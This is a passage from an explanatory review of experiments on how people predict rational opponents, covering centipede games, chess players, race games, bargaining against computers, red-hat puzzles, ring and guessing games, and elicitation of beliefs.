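| Winner takes nearly all | Lose $14, gain $4 | 78% | 68% ended at the first turn, and all by the third |

In the low-risk version, many players preferred to lose a dollar if it gave the opponent six more. Healy looked at each player's preferences over three turns at a time. In 44% of cases, these preferences favored passing whatever the opponent did, compared with 9% in the other two versions. Players with such preferences passed 90% of the time. Selfish players could therefore expect a pass at least 39% of the time, far more than the 17% they needed. Over half of the players without altruistic preferences put the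 chance of a pass above 39%.

These players could take advantage of real altruists without pretending to be altruists themselves, as selfish players do in McKelvey and Palfrey's model. But it is less clear that they understood why their opponents would pass. When Healy asked them to guess the opponent's preferences, selfish players guessed selfish ones 78% of the time, and altruists guessed altruistic ones 67% of the time. They gave only their best guess, so a selfish player may still have thought the opponent was quite likely to be an altruist. Even so, people seem to have predicted others' actions better than they understood their preferences.

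The last version is the closest of the three to the textbook game, because so few players wanted to give money away at that price. Most first players in that version did what backward induction prescribes. Healy lists several other researchers who also found that people take earlier when the total is fixed, including Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2004), who studied groups as well as individuals.

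Yun Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, compared players' stated beliefs in two three-turn games, one where the total payoff could grow and one where it was fixed. The 120 students played 15 rounds each, and Wang chose the payoffs so that selfish players needed the same confidence to pass in both games. In the growing game, players less often chose the best response to their own stated beliefs and less often expected opponents to respond in the opponents' own financial interest. Second players in the fixed-total game came to expect this more over the rounds, but those in the growing game did not. Wang attributes these differences to some players wanting a larger total for its own sake, which makes opponents harder to predict even for someone who knows the dollar payoffs.

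A deeper difficulty in predicting a rational optimizer in this game is that her best move depends on how her opponent would explain a move he thought impossible. Suppose Blue is sure that Red is rational and will take at turn 1, but she passes. If he decides that she is irrational and will pass again, his best response is to pass as well. But a rational Red who foresees this should pass at turn 1 to mislead him. The economist Philip Reny used this argument to show that backward induction requires players to keep believing in each other's rationality even after a move that seems to contradict it.

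Wang found that once the first player had passed, few second players were certain that this player was rational and also expected rational play from them. Healy had few surprised players to study, because those who expected a rational opponent to take seldom saw a pass. The handful in the winner-takes-nearly-all version became slightly more confident that the opponent was rational. The two studies addressed different questions, and Healy observed too few of these players to contradict Wang's finding.

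### Chess players and the centipede game

Chess players are practised at working out what follows from each possible move, so they should be among the people most likely to reason backwards. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play a six-turn game in which stopping on the first turn gave the first player $4 and the second $1. If neither player ever stopped, they would get $256 and $64. The first player stopped immediately in 69% of games. Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, did so every time.

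A tutorial based on their data, *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), gives the figures by rank. All 26 grandmasters who moved first stopped at once, as did 76% of international masters and 73% of federation masters, the next two ranks, compared with only 7.5% of students. In another experiment, students who faced chess players also came close to the equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on a player's own rationality and how rational they think their opponent is, not on kindness.

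However, the same data give some reason to doubt that stopping was the most profitable choice. The payoffs grow in the same proportions as McKelvey and Palfrey's, so here too passing pays if the opponent will pass back at least one time in seven. Of the 44 international and federation masters who moved first, eleven passed. Eight of their opponents then took, leaving the master $2, and three passed, after which the master took $16. The eleven earned $5.82 on average, compared with the $4 they could have had by stopping. Eleven games are too few to establish which choice was more profitable, but they don't show that the masters who passed had misjudged their opponents.

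*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) used the same payoffs at two American chess tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9% of first players stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did. Nearly 45% of games reached the fifth turn. Of the players who reached the last turn, 37% passed again, which cost them $64 for certain. First players who passed averaged $44.85, so a first player who stopped would have been making a very poor forecast.

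It is still unclear why two groups of strong chess players behaved so differently. Levitt and colleagues note that cooperation is common in tournament chess, where players sometimes agree to a draw or arrange in advance to split the prize money. One grandmaster who played on to the final turn told them that he would stop against an enemy, but his opponent was a friend. But players everywhere agree to draws, so this doesn't explain why only the American games lasted. Levitt and colleagues' players also met the same partner in other games, but that doesn't explain the difference either. They didn't know in advance that they would, and only 1.9% of those who played the centipede game first stopped at once.

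A difference in expectations may be enough to explain why the two studies disagree. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's subjects knew that they were facing another chess player, while Levitt and colleagues' subjects probably assumed it but were told only that somebody was in another room. More importantly, expectations in this game can be self-fulfilling. Taking is the best response if nearly everyone expects others to take, but passing becomes better once players see more than a one-in-seven chance that the other player will pass. Because that threshold is so low, a modest difference in what the players expected could have produced opposite results even if both groups reasoned equally well.

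### Race to 100

To measure players' reasoning separately from their expectations about opponents, Levitt and colleagues had the same players play Race to 100, a longer version of Race to 60. The winner gets $10 and the loser gets nothing, so players can't increase the total payout by being generous. A player in a winning position can win whatever the opponent does, so they don't need to predict the opponent's moves.

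When players could add 1 to 9, the second player could guarantee a win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57% of games, one of the players started on this path at 10 and never left it. When they could add 1 to 10, the first player had to open with 1 and then reach 12, 23, 34 and so on up to 89. Only 13% of games were on that path from the start. The reasoning is the same in both versions, but round numbers are easier to notice. Levitt and colleagues remark that a player in the second version could follow the winning plan to the end without the opponent noticing that there was a pattern.

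Most players found the answer only near the end. In the second version, about three quarters of those who had the chance to take control at 89 did so, but only about a fifth of those who had the chance at 78. Taking control at 78 requires just one more step of backward reasoning, and many of those who missed it were accomplished chess players. Their skill at looking ahead evidently did not carry over fully to an unfamiliar game.

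Success in the race was not systematically related to stopping early in the centipede game. Fifteen players made the best available move every time in both races. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none of the ten stopped immediately. Players who solved neither race until the very end passed about as often, so passing in the centipede game is poor evidence that someone can't reason backwards. The fifteen could solve a game, but they evidently didn't expect their opponents to act on the solution. Kindness also played some part, since two of the fifteen reached the last turn of the centipede game, where there was nothing left to forecast, and both passed.

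### Learning to look ahead

People learn to solve race games with practice. Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010) studied shorter races, in which players added 1 to 3 per turn to reach 15, or 1 to 4 to reach 17. In the first race, a player wins by landing on 3, 7, 11 and 15. Levitt and colleagues report that 46.5% of players in this experiment made no error on their first move over the first five rounds, and that players gradually switched from reasoning forwards from the current position to reasoning backwards from the end.

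Learning carries over only partly to other games. In an experiment by Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler, 14% of players solved the game on the first move the first time they played, and playing an easier version first helped. Levitt and colleagues found that after the 1-to-9 race, nearly 30% of pairs had solved the harder 1-to-10 race by the time the total reached 12, about twice the share when the 1-to-10 race came first. But players who started with the harder race did slightly worse on the easier one. Those who had just played the centipede game also did worse on the harder race, perhaps because they were still thinking about cooperation.

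Once players have learned to solve a game, they can judge whether someone else has. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, tested this with a game called Avoid 9. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number the first player just removed. For example, if the first player takes three, the second takes one, leaving five. Whatever the first player does next, the second can leave just one item, which the first player must take.

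Rampal then gave players a reason to choose the losing side. Before each game, both players said whether they wanted to go first or second, and the computer followed one of their choices at random. Winning as the second player paid 200 points, winning as the first paid 500, and losing paid 50. Against a rational optimizer, going first is certain to lose. But if *p* is the chance that the opponent will make a mistake and let the first player win, going first is worthwhile when

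500*p* + 50(1 − *p*) ≥ 200, that is, when *p* ≥ 1/3.

In the first experiment, 74 students practiced for 12 rounds and then played in a mixed group with 80 newcomers. Each player knew whether the opponent had practiced. Against each other, the experienced students generally asked to go second. Against newcomers, they asked to go first significantly more often, giving up a sure win for the chance of a larger one. In a second experiment, they learned only how the opponent had just done in a similar game against a computer, and were again more willing to go first if the opponent had lost.

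This is unusually good evidence that people can predict how far ahead someone else will look. In the centipede game, a player might pass against a student because she expects him to be careless or because she expects him to be generous. In Avoid 9, nobody can share the prize, so generosity is not a plausible explanation. Rampal thinks this partly reconciles the two chess studies, since players do respond to an opponent's ability to reason backwards, as Palacios-Huerta and Volij supposed. However, the experienced students had recently been beginners themselves, and they were predicting people who knew less than they did.

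The newcomers made fewer mistakes as the box emptied. Rampal found that a model of limited foresight, in which players can look only a certain number of turns ahead, fitted these mistakes better than level-k models did. A player who can see two turns ahead will blunder early and play well near the end, as the chess players did in Race to 100, whereas a player who chooses without strategy should err in much the same way throughout the game.

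### Limited foresight on The Price Is Right

Laboratory prizes are small, and people may not think very hard for $10. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2026) uses more than 40 years of data from the American television show The Price Is Right. In each episode, three contestants take turns at a wheel marked from 5 to 100 in steps of five. Each can stop after one spin or spin again and add the two numbers. Whoever comes closest to 100 without going over wins a place in the next stage, where the prizes are worth thousands of dollars.

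The last contestant has an easy choice because she knows the score to beat. The first contestant has to allow for two people who have yet to spin. Suppose she gets 60 on her first spin. With only one rival left to spin, she would win about 34% of the time by stopping and 26% by spinning again, assuming that the rival plays well and that each is equally likely to win a tie. With two rivals, she would win only about 12% of the time by stopping and about 19% by spinning again. She should stop on 55 or more against one rival, but only on 70 or more against two.

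Klein Teeselink and colleagues found that contestants systematically departed from the best strategy, and that many seemed to be trying to beat only the next contestant. A first contestant who thinks this way will stop on 55, 60 or 65 when she should spin again. She is choosing well, but for a simpler game in which the next contestant is her only opponent. A model that combined this short-sightedness with random mistakes, which become rarer the more a contestant stands to lose from them, explained the choices well.

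Contestants might also stop too soon because of omission bias, a preference for losing by doing nothing over losing by their own action. A second spin can take a contestant over 100 and eliminate her immediately. The second contestant's choices help to distinguish this bias from short-sightedness. Once she is ahead of the first, she has only one rival left, so if she still stops too soon, the reason can't be that she looked no further than the next contestant.

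Contestants' choices improved over the period, which Klein Teeselink and colleagues interpret as learning. Contestants rarely play more than once, so they probably learned mostly by watching others spin.

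## Do people predict better when told that the opponent is fully rational?

The chess players and game-show contestants faced other people, who make mistakes, do favors and hold grudges. Experimenters can remove these complications by using a known-rational opponent, a computer that always makes the best choice, and telling subjects in advance that it does. If subjects still choose badly, they have most likely failed to work out the computer's choice or to find the best reply to it.

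### Bargaining over a shrinking sum

*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) studied a game in which two players have three rounds to agree on how to divide a sum of money that shrinks each round. Its forerunner, *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993), used a sum of $5.00 that shrank to $2.50 in the second round and $1.25 in the third. Suppose Ann makes the first offer. If Ben rejects it, he makes the second offer, and if Ann rejects that, she makes the last one. If Ben rejects the last offer, neither gets anything.

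In the third round, Ben has to choose between Ann's offer and nothing, so she can keep nearly all of the $1.25. She will therefore reject anything less than $1.25 in the second round, so Ben has to offer her that much, which leaves him the other $1.25. In the first round, he will reject anything less than $1.25, so Ann should offer him $1.25 and keep $3.75.

When people played each other, they offered $2.11 on average, closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to the equilibrium. They may have forecast badly, but they may also have been kind, or afraid that the other player would reject a low offer out of spite. Johnson and colleagues therefore had some subjects bargain with a computer. According to the instructions, which Chen and colleagues reprint, the computer tried to make as much money as possible for itself, regardless of what the subject made, and expected the subject to try to make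 money too.

In a 1998 working paper by Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, offers to the computer averaged $1.84, which was 59 cents more than necessary, even though the computer could neither benefit from generosity nor reject an offer out of spite. After the experimenters taught other subjects backward induction, those subjects offered the same kind of computer an average of $1.22, almost exactly the equilibrium amount.

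A player may make a generous offer because she doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose Ann sees that Ben could reject her offer and would then have $2.50 to divide. If she stops there, she may think he could keep all of it, and so offer him $2.50. She would also offer $2.50 if she wanted to be fair, so we can't tell from offers alone whether a player wants equality or stops looking ahead one round too early.

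### Which boxes people opened

To see how far ahead people looked, Johnson and colleagues hid the three sums behind boxes on a computer screen. Subjects could open the boxes as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and they could not write the sums down. The sums varied from game to game, so subjects couldn't rely on memory. Someone working backwards should open the third-round box first, then go back and forth between the third and second, and then between the second and first.

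*Measuring cognition in economic decisions* (Crawford, 2015) reports that about 10% of untrained subjects playing each other never opened the third-round box. They could not have worked out the equilibrium offer, which depends on the sum in that box. Many others opened all three boxes but didn't follow the backward pattern. The further a subject's search was from that pattern, the further her decisions were from the equilibrium.

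In principle, someone could open the boxes in any order, memorize the sums and then reason backwards in her head. But the trained subjects, who evidently used backward induction since they offered the right amount, opened the boxes in nearly the expected order. So most people who searched differently were probably thinking differently. Some seem to have treated the first round as the whole game, and others to have looked only one round ahead.

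Johnson and colleagues also paired trained subjects with untrained ones in the bargaining game. Offers ended up about halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11, at roughly $1.68. Evidently, it was not enough for one player to know how to solve the game if the other player didn't know how.

### The puzzle of the red hats

The dirty-faces game, also known as the red-hat puzzle, tests the same ability without bargaining. Each player wears a red or a white hat and can see everyone's hat except her own. Everyone knows that at least one hat is red. In each round, the players simultaneously say that their own hat is red, that it is white, or that they can't tell yet, and then hear one another's answers.

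Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, put each subject in a group with three computers. The instructions explained that the computers faced the same problem as the subject and always gave the logically correct answer. Suppose Ann is the subject. How far she has to reason depends on how many red hats she sees:

- If she sees none, her own hat must be red, because at least one is. This takes one step.
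- If she sees one, she should imagine that her own hat is white. The computer in the red hat would then see only white hats and would answer "red" in the first round. If it says that it can't know, her hat must be red. This takes two steps.
- If she sees two, she should again imagine that her own hat is white. Each computer in a red hat would then see just one other red hat and would use the two-step argument to answer "red" in the second round. If both still say that they can't know, her hat is red. This takes three steps.

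If she sees three red hats, the same argument needs one more step. After the first step, solving the puzzle means predicting what a perfect reasoner would say in an imagined situation and comparing that with what it actually says. Subjects who did a series of puzzles lost money for each wrong answer, while those who did only one had a chance of a cash prize if they solved it.

Across all their attempts, the 249 participants solved 99% of the one-step puzzles, 75% of the two-step puzzles, 44% of the three-step puzzles and 40% of the four-step puzzles. If each step were equally likely to go wrong, the success rate should have dropped much more between three steps and four. People who could manage three steps had apparently grasped the general principle. Bayer and Renou sum this up as "One, two, three, epiphany" in *Measuring the Depth of Iteration in Humans*, a paper on their pilot experiment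 with 94 subjects.

People do much worse when the other players are human. In a version by Bayer and Chan (2009) with a single equilibrium, people gave the equilibrium answer in 40% of two-step cases and 19% of three-step cases. This is expected because the argument fails if the other players might be wrong. If Ben wears the only red hat that Ann sees and says he can't tell the color of his own, she can conclude that hers is red only if she trusts his reasoning. Bayer and Renou warn that such comparisons are difficult, and many of their own subjects did better because they solved several puzzles in a row. But the difference is large, and doubt about other people probably explains much of it.

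### Ring games with computers and with recorded choices

Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having the same students play the same games against both kinds of opponent. They analyzed the choices of 293 students at National Taiwan University. In one condition, the students played against computers, and the instructions described the computers in three sentences. The first said that the computers "aim to earn as much payoff as possible for themselves." The second said that each computer believes every participant will try to do the same, and the third said that it believes every participant believes the first sentence. Each sentence lets a student deduce one more step of the computers' reasoning.

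In the other condition, the students played against choices that other students had already made against the computers. Their own choices could not affect those students' earnings, so fairness should not matter in either condition. The difference between the conditions therefore shows the effect of doubts about the opponents' reasoning. About half of the students played the computers first, and nobody learned any results until the end.

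One of the games was the four-player ring game, which Terri Kneeland introduced in 2015 to measure depth of reasoning and which Jin later adapted. As in Jin's experiment, each player's payoff depends on her own choice (here *a*, *b* or *c*) and the next player's, and reasoning starts from the fourth player's dominant action. The students played two versions that differed only in the fourth player's payoffs, and they took each position in turn:

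| Position | Equilibrium choice, version 1 | Equilibrium choice, version 2 | Secure action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | *b* | *c* | (has a dominant action) |
| Third | *c* | *b* | *a* |
| Second | *c* | *a* | *b* |
| First | *b* | *c* | *a* |

A student in the first position has the same payoff table in both versions but should choose differently, because the change in the fourth player's payoffs affects everyone else. Kneeland reasoned that people who think only a step or two ahead would not react to changes further away than that, so the changes they ignored would indicate their depth. But more than three quarters of participants in Lim and Xiong (2016) changed their choices between two identical ring games. Chen and colleagues therefore used a simpler measure, the number of rounds of iterated elimination that a student's choices survive.

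In the fourth position, over 97% of the students chose the dominant action in both versions, whether they were playing against the computers or the recorded choices, so they could read a payoff table and recognize an action that was always best. In each of the first three positions, equilibrium play was 10 to 15 percentage points more common against the computers. In the second position, for example, which is two steps from the dominant action, 37% made the equilibrium choice in both versions against the computers, compared with 23% against the recorded choices.

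Many of the other students played safe. In the second position, 35% chose the secure action both times against the computers, almost as many as chose the equilibrium. In the first position, 38% did so against the computers and 44% against the recorded choices. A student who has deduced what the next player will do faces no risk and doesn't need a secure action. These students knew that the computers would choose rationally, but apparently couldn't work out what that choice would be, so they played as if the computers were unpredictable. Students who reasoned correctly in the last two positions but no further were more likely to play safe in the other two positions against the computers (42%) than against the recorded choices (24%).

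### Guessing games and the stability of levels

The same students played three two-person guessing games much like Ann and Ben's. Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 100 and earned more the closer it was to *p* times the other player's number, with *p* equal to 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. In all three, iterated elimination leaves only 1. With *p* = 1/2, it removes the numbers above 50, then those above 25 and so on, just as in Ann and Ben's game. The table shows the guesses that mark each order of rationality:

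| Order of rationality | *p* = 1/3 | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34–100 | 51–100 | 68–100 |
| First | 12–33 | 26–50 | 46–67 |
| Second | 5–11 | 14–25 | 31–45 |
| Third | 2–4 | 8–13 | 21–30 |
| Fourth or higher | 1 | 1–7 | 1–20 |

Unlike the level-k model, these bands don't require assuming how an unthinking player would guess. But a student can still guess low by luck, so Chen and colleagues gave each student the lowest order she showed in any of the three games.

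Against the computers, 30% of students reached the fourth order, compared with 16% against the recorded choices. The next table shows all the results against the computers. The last column, calculated from Chen and colleagues' data, gives each student the lower of her two results:

| Order of rationality | Ring games | Guessing games | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 15% | 15% |
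| First | 41% | 38% | 51% |
| Second | 25% | 11% | 12% |
| Third | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Fourth | 25% | 30% | 18% |

Only 52 of the 293 students (18%) reached the fourth order in both games, but this was more than twice the 20 who did so against the recorded choices. Two thirds did not reliably get beyond the first order. Most of these students avoided choices that could never be best, but did not consistently account for their opponent doing the same.

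Chen and colleagues conclude that depth of reasoning may be a persistent trait that shows once people stop worrying about the opponent's rationality. The evidence is modest. Against the computers, 38% of students had the same order in both games, compared with about 33% expected by chance, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). Against the recorded choices, 41% had the same order, compared with 40% expected by chance.

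Most of the stability comes from the students at the top. Of the 74 who reached the fourth order in the ring games, 52 also reached it in the guessing games. Of the 73 at the second order in the ring games, only five stayed there and 39 fell to the first. None of the 25 at the third order stayed there. Students in the middle may not have been reasoning in steps, only avoiding choices that looked bad. So someone who can predict a rational opponent in one small game can probably do it in another, but a middling result is a poor guide to how the person will do next time.

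Other tests suggest that the students' reasoning ability mattered. In one, students had to plan ahead for a later choice of their own, with no opponent. Those who did so correctly averaged about half an order higher in the ring games against the computers and 0.8 of an order higher in the guessing games. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test also predicted success, but memory for strings of digits did not.

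### Did subjects understand and believe the description?

Subjects may not have understood or believed what the experimenters told them about the computers. In that case, they would still have been unsure what to expect, and their mistakes would be weaker evidence about their ability to reason.

Doubt about the computer's rationality probably does not explain most of the overpayment in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. Teaching people backward induction shows them how to work out the computer's choice but gives them no new reason to believe that the computer is rational, yet it eliminated the remaining overpayment. Subjects may also have guessed from the lesson what the experimenters wanted to see, but they opened the boxes in a different order after training, so they were not simply copying an answer.

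Bayer and Renou tested for misunderstanding directly. When a subject's own hat is white, the computers in red hats announce their color before she has to announce hers, so she can see that they have reasoned correctly and have relied on her to do the same. When her hat is red, she gets no such evidence and has to trust the description. If subjects doubted the computers, they should have done worse when their own hats were red, but the 129 people who attempted a single puzzle did not. Only about 18 of them attempted each of the seven versions of the puzzle, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

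Misunderstanding the rules also seems to explain little. Subjects answered control questions before starting, and those who got them all right solved 46% of the three-step puzzles, only slightly more than the 44% for all subjects.

A good description of the opponent can also come close to explaining how to solve the game, as in "the computer knows that you know it is rational." Bayer and Renou left out a full account of the computers' beliefs partly for this reason and partly because they feared that it would confuse some people. Chen and colleagues' three sentences may have taught some students to eliminate dominated choices, in which case some of the improvement against computers came from instruction.

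In the guessing games, the share of students who guessed exactly 1 was 13 to 16 percentage points higher against the computers, but the other guesses did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The description of the opponent therefore seems to have helped mainly students who could already find the solution, or nearly could, and made little difference to anyone else. If it had merely strengthened everyone's confidence in the opponent, many students should have moved part of the way down, say from 40 to 25.

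### Right forecast, wrong reply

A player can also predict her opponent correctly and then choose badly. The clearest evidence comes from tasks in which the experimenters tell players how their opponents will behave, so there is nothing to predict. In Hanaki and colleagues' version of Beard and Beil's game, first players knew which reply the computer would choose and still played safe in 23% of choices. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, only 49% of students gave close to the best reply to opponents who guessed at random. Subjects did better on a similar task in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), which was mainly about AI opponents. In that experiment, 59 of 72 subjects (82%) gave the best reply to computers that picked numbers at random.

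So between a fifth and a half of people may fail to find the best reply even when they know what the opponent will choose, at least when finding it requires some arithmetic. In number-guessing games, this makes people look like worse forecasters than they are. It matters less in the ring game, where a player who knows the next player's choice only has to find the largest of three payoffs. Since over 97% of the students recognized a dominant action, most of those who chose wrongly in that game probably never worked out what the next player would do.

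### How much is doubt and how much is computation?

The comparisons between human and computer opponents allow a rough division. The table shows how much of the departure from equilibrium disappears when people face a known-rational opponent:

| Task | Against people | Against computers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red hats, two steps: wrong answers | 60% | 25% | 59% |
| Red hats, three steps: wrong answers | 81% | 56% | 31% |
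| Ring game, second position: choices off the equilibrium | 77% | 63% | 18% |
| Bargaining: average offer above $1.25 | 86 cents | 59 cents | 31% |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The red-hat results come from different groups of people. The bargaining figure combines doubt about the opponent with fairness and fear of spite, so Crawford attributes about half of the excess in that game to a desire for revenge and half to limited thinking, but Johnson and colleagues themselves thought most of it was due to limited computation. The ring game gives the best estimate of doubt alone, because the same students faced both kinds of opponent and fairness played no part. Departing from equilibrium is also always a mistake against these computers, but not always against people.

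Still, the table suggests that doubt about the opponent's rationality matters most when the forecast takes few steps. In the two-step puzzle, the opponent only has to notice something obvious, and over half of the failures disappear when people can be sure it will. In the other three tasks, the opponent also has to predict someone, and about 70% to 80% of the departure remains. Even when people are certain that the opponent is rational, they usually can't predict its choice if that choice depends on its own forecast.

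People can get better at such forecasts, however. Alaoui and colleagues (2020), whose work Chen and colleagues discuss, found that people reasoned further after an explanation of the equilibrium strategy. Practice can help even without an explanation. When Bayer and Renou's subjects repeated the same puzzles, their chance of success rose by 9 to 15 percentage points, and it rose even for those who were never told whether their answers were right. In the pilot, each extra minute spent on the decisive question was associated with a 36-point higher chance of solving the puzzle, though the people who thought longest may have been the ones who had noticed there was something to work out.

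## How accurate are people when asked outright for a prediction?

Experimenters can separate wrong forecasts from poor replies to correct ones by asking players what they expect their opponent to do. The answers show three recurring mistakes. People underestimate how many steps of reasoning others use, overestimate how randomly others choose, and assume that others approach the game as they do.

### Paying for honest predictions

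Some ways of paying people for accurate predictions reward them for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose Ann is 70% sure that Ben will pass, and the experimenter pays her $10 times the probability she assigned to what he actually does. Reporting 70% earns her $7 if he passes and $3 if he doesn't, or $5.80 on average. Reporting 100% earns her $10 if he passes and nothing if he doesn't, or $7 on average.

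A quadratic scoring rule solves this problem. The experimenter pays Ann $10 minus $10 times the square of her error. Her error is the gap between her stated probability that Ben passes and the outcome, which counts as 100% if he passes and 0% if he doesn't.

| Ann's report | Pay if Ben passes | Pay if he doesn't | Average if she is really 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
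| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.80 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

Ann now does best by reporting what she believes, though the reward for precision is small. If she believes 70% but says 60%, she loses ten cents on average. She may also prefer to say 50% because it pays $7.50 whatever happens, so cautious people can seem less sure of their predictions than they are.

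### Does the opponent look ahead?

Hedden and Zhang asked for simpler predictions in *What do you think I think you think?* (2002). Their game starts in cell A, where the player can stop or move on to B. In B, the opponent can stop or move on to C, and in C the player makes a final choice between staying there and moving to D. In *I Do Know What You Think I Think*, Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues, who later revised the experiment, give an example with these payoffs:

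| Cell | Player's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

An opponent who looks only at the next cell will move from B to C, because C gives him 3 instead of 2. The player would then move from C to D and end up with 2, so she should stop in A and take 3. An opponent who looks further ahead will see that she would move from C to D, where he gets only 1. He will therefore stop in B, which gives her 4, so she should move from A to B.

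Hedden and Zhang's subjects first predicted what the opponent would do in B and then made their own choice in A. At first they tended to assume that he looked only one cell ahead. When he looked further, their predictions allowed for this in only about 25% of the early games, rising gradually to between 65% and 70% by the end. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time, so the subjects evidently had the wrong idea of the opponent rather than just being unsure about him. Their own moves generally followed from their predictions, so most of their mistakes came from predicting wrongly.

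The starting assumption was fairly reasonable, since some opponents did look only one cell ahead and subjects had to find out which kind they faced. Their slowness to correct it is stronger evidence that they had difficulty. Meijering and colleagues suspected that the practice games were partly responsible. In those games, the opponent's best move was the same whether or not he thought about the player's last choice, so subjects could succeed without considering what he expected them to do, and they then had to unlearn this habit.

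Meijering and colleagues gave 95 psychology students one of two kinds of training. Some played 24 practice games like Hedden and Zhang's. Others started with games in which only they made a choice, then played games in which the opponent also moved, and finally games in which they could reply to that move. In the test games, anyone who assumed that the opponent looked only one cell ahead would choose wrongly. The first group chose correctly 80% of the time and the second 89.8%.

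These students did much better than Hedden and Zhang's subjects, even with the older kind of training. According to Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, the students knew that the computer would choose rationally to get the highest payoff for itself. They therefore had less to find out, which may be part of the reason they did better. The game also needs fewer steps than the harder ring games and hat puzzles, in which most people failed even against an opponent they knew was rational.

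Students who were asked for predictions also played better. In the first half of the test, some students had to predict the computer's move before choosing their own. This group chose correctly 88.7% of the time over the whole test, compared with 81.1% for those who made no predictions. The gap narrowed in the second half, when nobody had to predict, mainly because the other students improved. But the students who made predictions also learned whether each one was right, and this feedback may have helped them more than being asked to predict.

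The psychologist Goodie found that people had even less difficulty with a purely competitive game. According to Medical Xpress (2010), students moved around a set of numbered spaces together with an opponent, taking turns deciding whether to stop or go on. The students had a better chance of winning on high numbers and the opponent on low ones. The students moved easily and consistently from reasoning about the opponent's next choice to reasoning about what the opponent expected of them. This may be because whatever is good for one player in such a game is bad for the other, so the student has only one set of payoffs to keep in mind.

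### Marble games with a rational but unpredictable computer

Knowing that a computer is rational is less useful if its beliefs are unknown. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) created this situation with a marble game played at the University of Groningen. The marble falls through a series of trapdoors, some controlled by the player and some by the computer, and lands in a bin that holds a prize for each of them. Players read that the computer "plays the best response to the plan it thinks that you have", but the instructions did not specify that plan. The computer often opened with a move that backward induction rules out.

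Fifty students played 48 of these games. In some rounds, the experimenters asked what they had expected the computer to do next, and the students could answer left, right or neither. They earned four cents for every marble they won but nothing for a correct prediction, so they had little reason to think hard about their predictions. The questions did not noticeably affect play, unlike in Meijering and colleagues' experiment. Students who answered them in four rounds made much the same choices as those who answered them in two.

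The computer's next move was predictable in some of the games. In the 2017 experiment, Ghosh and colleagues gave another 50 students games with new payoffs. One of them works like this:

- The computer moves first and can end the game with a sure prize of more than 3 marbles.
- If it goes on, the player can stop with 2 marbles or go on.
- If the player goes on, the computer can stop with 3, leaving the player 1, or go on.
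- If the computer goes on, the player makes the last choice. Her better option pays her 4 and the computer 1, while the other pays the computer 6.

Suppose the computer passes up its first prize. A rational optimizer wouldn't do this and then settle for 3, so it must be playing for the 6. The player can therefore predict that it will go on again, and she should go on too and collect 4. Inferring an opponent's plans from earlier moves is called forward induction.

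Ghosh and colleagues also used a shortened version that begins with the player's first move. The computer has not yet passed up any marbles, so the player has no earlier choice from which to infer its plans. Backward induction predicts that the computer would take the 3 marbles, because the player would leave it only 1 at the end. She should therefore stop immediately and keep her 2.

In the full game, players went on and reached the last trapdoor 181 of the 300 times they got to move. This would suggest fairly good forecasting only if they had also stopped in the shortened version, and just 13 of the 50 students stopped there in more than half of their eight attempts. Many students evidently went on whether or not the computer had given them a reason to. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that neither backward nor forward induction explains most of the choices.

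The students' explanations suggest that many instead assumed the computer would approach risk as they did. Based on a count of the classifications that Ghosh and colleagues published, 37 of the 40 students who described taking a risk themselves also expected the computer to take risks, compared with two of the other ten.

This looks like projection, but the students' forecasts may instead have shaped their choices. Going on is worthwhile only if the computer also goes on, so a student who expected a daring computer had good reason to be daring herself. The researchers also inferred both attitudes from the same answers, which could have made them seem more closely linked than they were.

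A student's comment from the 2016 experiment shows a different mistake. The student correctly assumed that the computer would choose the option with the highest expected value, but had it predict the player's choice badly. If the computer could get either 4 marbles or 1 by going on, the student averaged these to 2.5 and concluded that it would go on rather than take a sure 2. Averaging the prizes treats the player's choice as a coin toss, but the player controlled the last trapdoor and may have had a clear reason to prefer one bin.

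The students might have reasoned differently about a human opponent, but probably not by much. Hedden and Zhang told some subjects they were playing a person, although everyone was playing a computer. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the two groups made similar decisions, and only about 10% of participants later said they had suspected a computer.

### Stated beliefs that do not match choices

Hedden and Zhang's subjects usually acted on their predictions, but people playing more complicated games often don't. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 two-person games with three actions each and state how likely the opponent was to choose each action. The subjects' choices were best responses to these stated beliefs in only about half of the games, compared with the third that choosing at random would produce.

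Arithmetic is part of the problem. In Hedden and Zhang's game, a player who has predicted the opponent's move only has to compare two payoffs. In a game with three actions per player, she has to weight the three payoffs for each of her actions by the probabilities she has just stated, then compare the totals.

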